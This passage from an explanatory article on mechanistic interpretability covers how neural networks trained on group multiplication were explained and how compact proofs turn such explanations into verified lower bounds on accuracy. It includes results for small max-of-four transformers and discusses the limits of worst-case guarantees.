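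This is enough to explain why the correct product gets the highest score. If the points are at distance 1 from the centre, an active neuron subtracts its activation from the score of every candidate that passes its test and adds a quarter of its activation to the score of every other candidate. A neuron is active only if the correct product fails its test, so no neuron lowers the correct product's score. As long as the five values differ, every wrong candidate passes the test of at least one active neuron and so scores lower than the correct product. This gap depends only on how the candidate differs from the correct product, so the margin between the correct product and the next-highest candidate is the same for all 14,400 pairs.

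The explanation also shows why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The other representation needs at least 10 points instead of 5, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write a program, called a verifier, that takes in a network's weights and an explanation and calculates a number B such that

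B ≤ the network's true accuracy on all possible inputs

This has to hold even if the explanation is false, so a researcher can't raise B by making things up. The amount of computation the verifier needs is also measured. A record of that computation serves as the proof, so a faster verifier gives a shorter, or more compact, proof.

Two verifiers need no explanation. One always returns 0 percent and costs nothing. The other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy, which is impossible for a language model because there are far too many inputs. An explanation is useful if it gives a high B for less computation than checking everything. For the group networks, the verifier works in four steps:

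1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates a lower limit on the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. For each pair of inputs, it calculates an upper limit on how much of that margin the real network could lose through its differences from the idealised one.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible loss. Their share of all pairs is B.

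If the idealised network scores the right answer 10 points above the next-highest answer, and the real network's margin can be at most 4 points smaller, the real network must be right. If the margin could be 12 points smaller, the verifier can't count that pair as correct, even if the real network gets it right.

Under Wu and colleagues' explanation, the margin is the same for every pair, so the verifier can find it by running the idealised network once. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. The saving grows with the size of the group, because the work increases with the square of the number of elements instead of the cube.

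The guarantee B averaged 50.4 percent because it was close to 100 percent for about half of the networks and 0 for the others. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of the networks didn't fit the explanation. In some, the direction varied between neurons, and in others, some of the 25 tests were missing. Without the 45 networks that had either problem, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent. That average is somewhat inflated, because the researchers identified the problems by studying networks that had failed. Still, almost perfect accuracy had not revealed that they understood only about half of their networks.

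The coset explanation scored 0 percent on every network. The paper gives no separate score for the matrix explanation, but reports that neither earlier explanation was enough on its own to give a useful guarantee.

### Why vague explanations get weak guarantees

A verifier has to assume the least favourable combination of everything the explanation doesn't specify. Under the coset explanation, a neuron's values are constant on certain blocks and cancel in the right places, but the explanation doesn't specify how large the other totals are or how exactly they affect the scores. The right answer had a positive margin in the idealised networks, but the possible loss in the real networks was much larger than that margin.

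Gross and colleagues call this a "pessimal ablation" because it gives the unexplained parts whichever values hurt performance most. Like the adversary that Redwood's researchers suggested for causal scrubbing, it keeps errors that cancel by chance from raising the score, but the proof also covers every possible input.

A false explanation gets a weak guarantee for a similar reason. If it describes weights the network doesn't have, the idealised network will differ a lot from the real one, and the possible loss will exceed the margin.

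Gross and colleagues tested the link between understanding and guarantees on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has a single attention head, which gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. The table shows four of their verifiers, of which those that need less compute rely more heavily on the explanation.

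| Verifier | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the attention and copying steps separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention to larger numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one mathematical shortcut | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second verifier's guarantee is less than five percentage points lower than the first's, and it needs about four million times less computation. It uses a proof that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the rest. Among verifiers that needed less computation and simplified the attention step to a single pattern, guarantees tended to be higher for networks that fitted the pattern more closely.

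*Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on how to judge interpretability research, recommends compact proofs for testing any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it. It argues that the method rewards accuracy, through the level of performance the proof guarantees, and simplicity, through the computation needed to check the proof.

### What a guarantee leaves open

The verifiers in the last two rows of the table use almost the same amount of computation and the same description of the network, but one guarantee is twice as high as the other. The higher guarantee comes from a better way of bounding a sum, so B also depends on the researchers' skill at writing proofs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset verifier may have made needlessly harsh assumptions. They regard a high guarantee as strong evidence for an explanation, but don't regard a low one as strong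 evidence against it. The 0 percent score means that they couldn't derive the networks' accuracy from the coset explanation, although its observations about individual neurons were correct.

The choice of performance measure matters here too, because Wu and colleagues' methods gave no meaningful guarantee about loss, even for networks with a high guaranteed accuracy. The explanation also covers fewer networks on some other groups. It failed for 48 percent of the networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78 percent of those trained on even permutations of five.

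Larger networks would be much harder to verify. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of the matrices behind the attention step separately. The errors were small, but the researchers couldn't explain why these errors didn't add up, so the proof had to allow for the worst combination. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Such errors can grow with each additional layer. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens, but those would no longer be guarantees.

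Even a short proof that guarantees high accuracy doesn't single out one mechanism, because another explanation might support an equally short proof, much as different alignment maps can match one network to different algorithms. Wu and colleagues also describe their circuit as a flat boundary that separates the identity matrix from the matrices of all other permutations. Both descriptions lead to the same idealised weights, so both would get the same score from the verifier.
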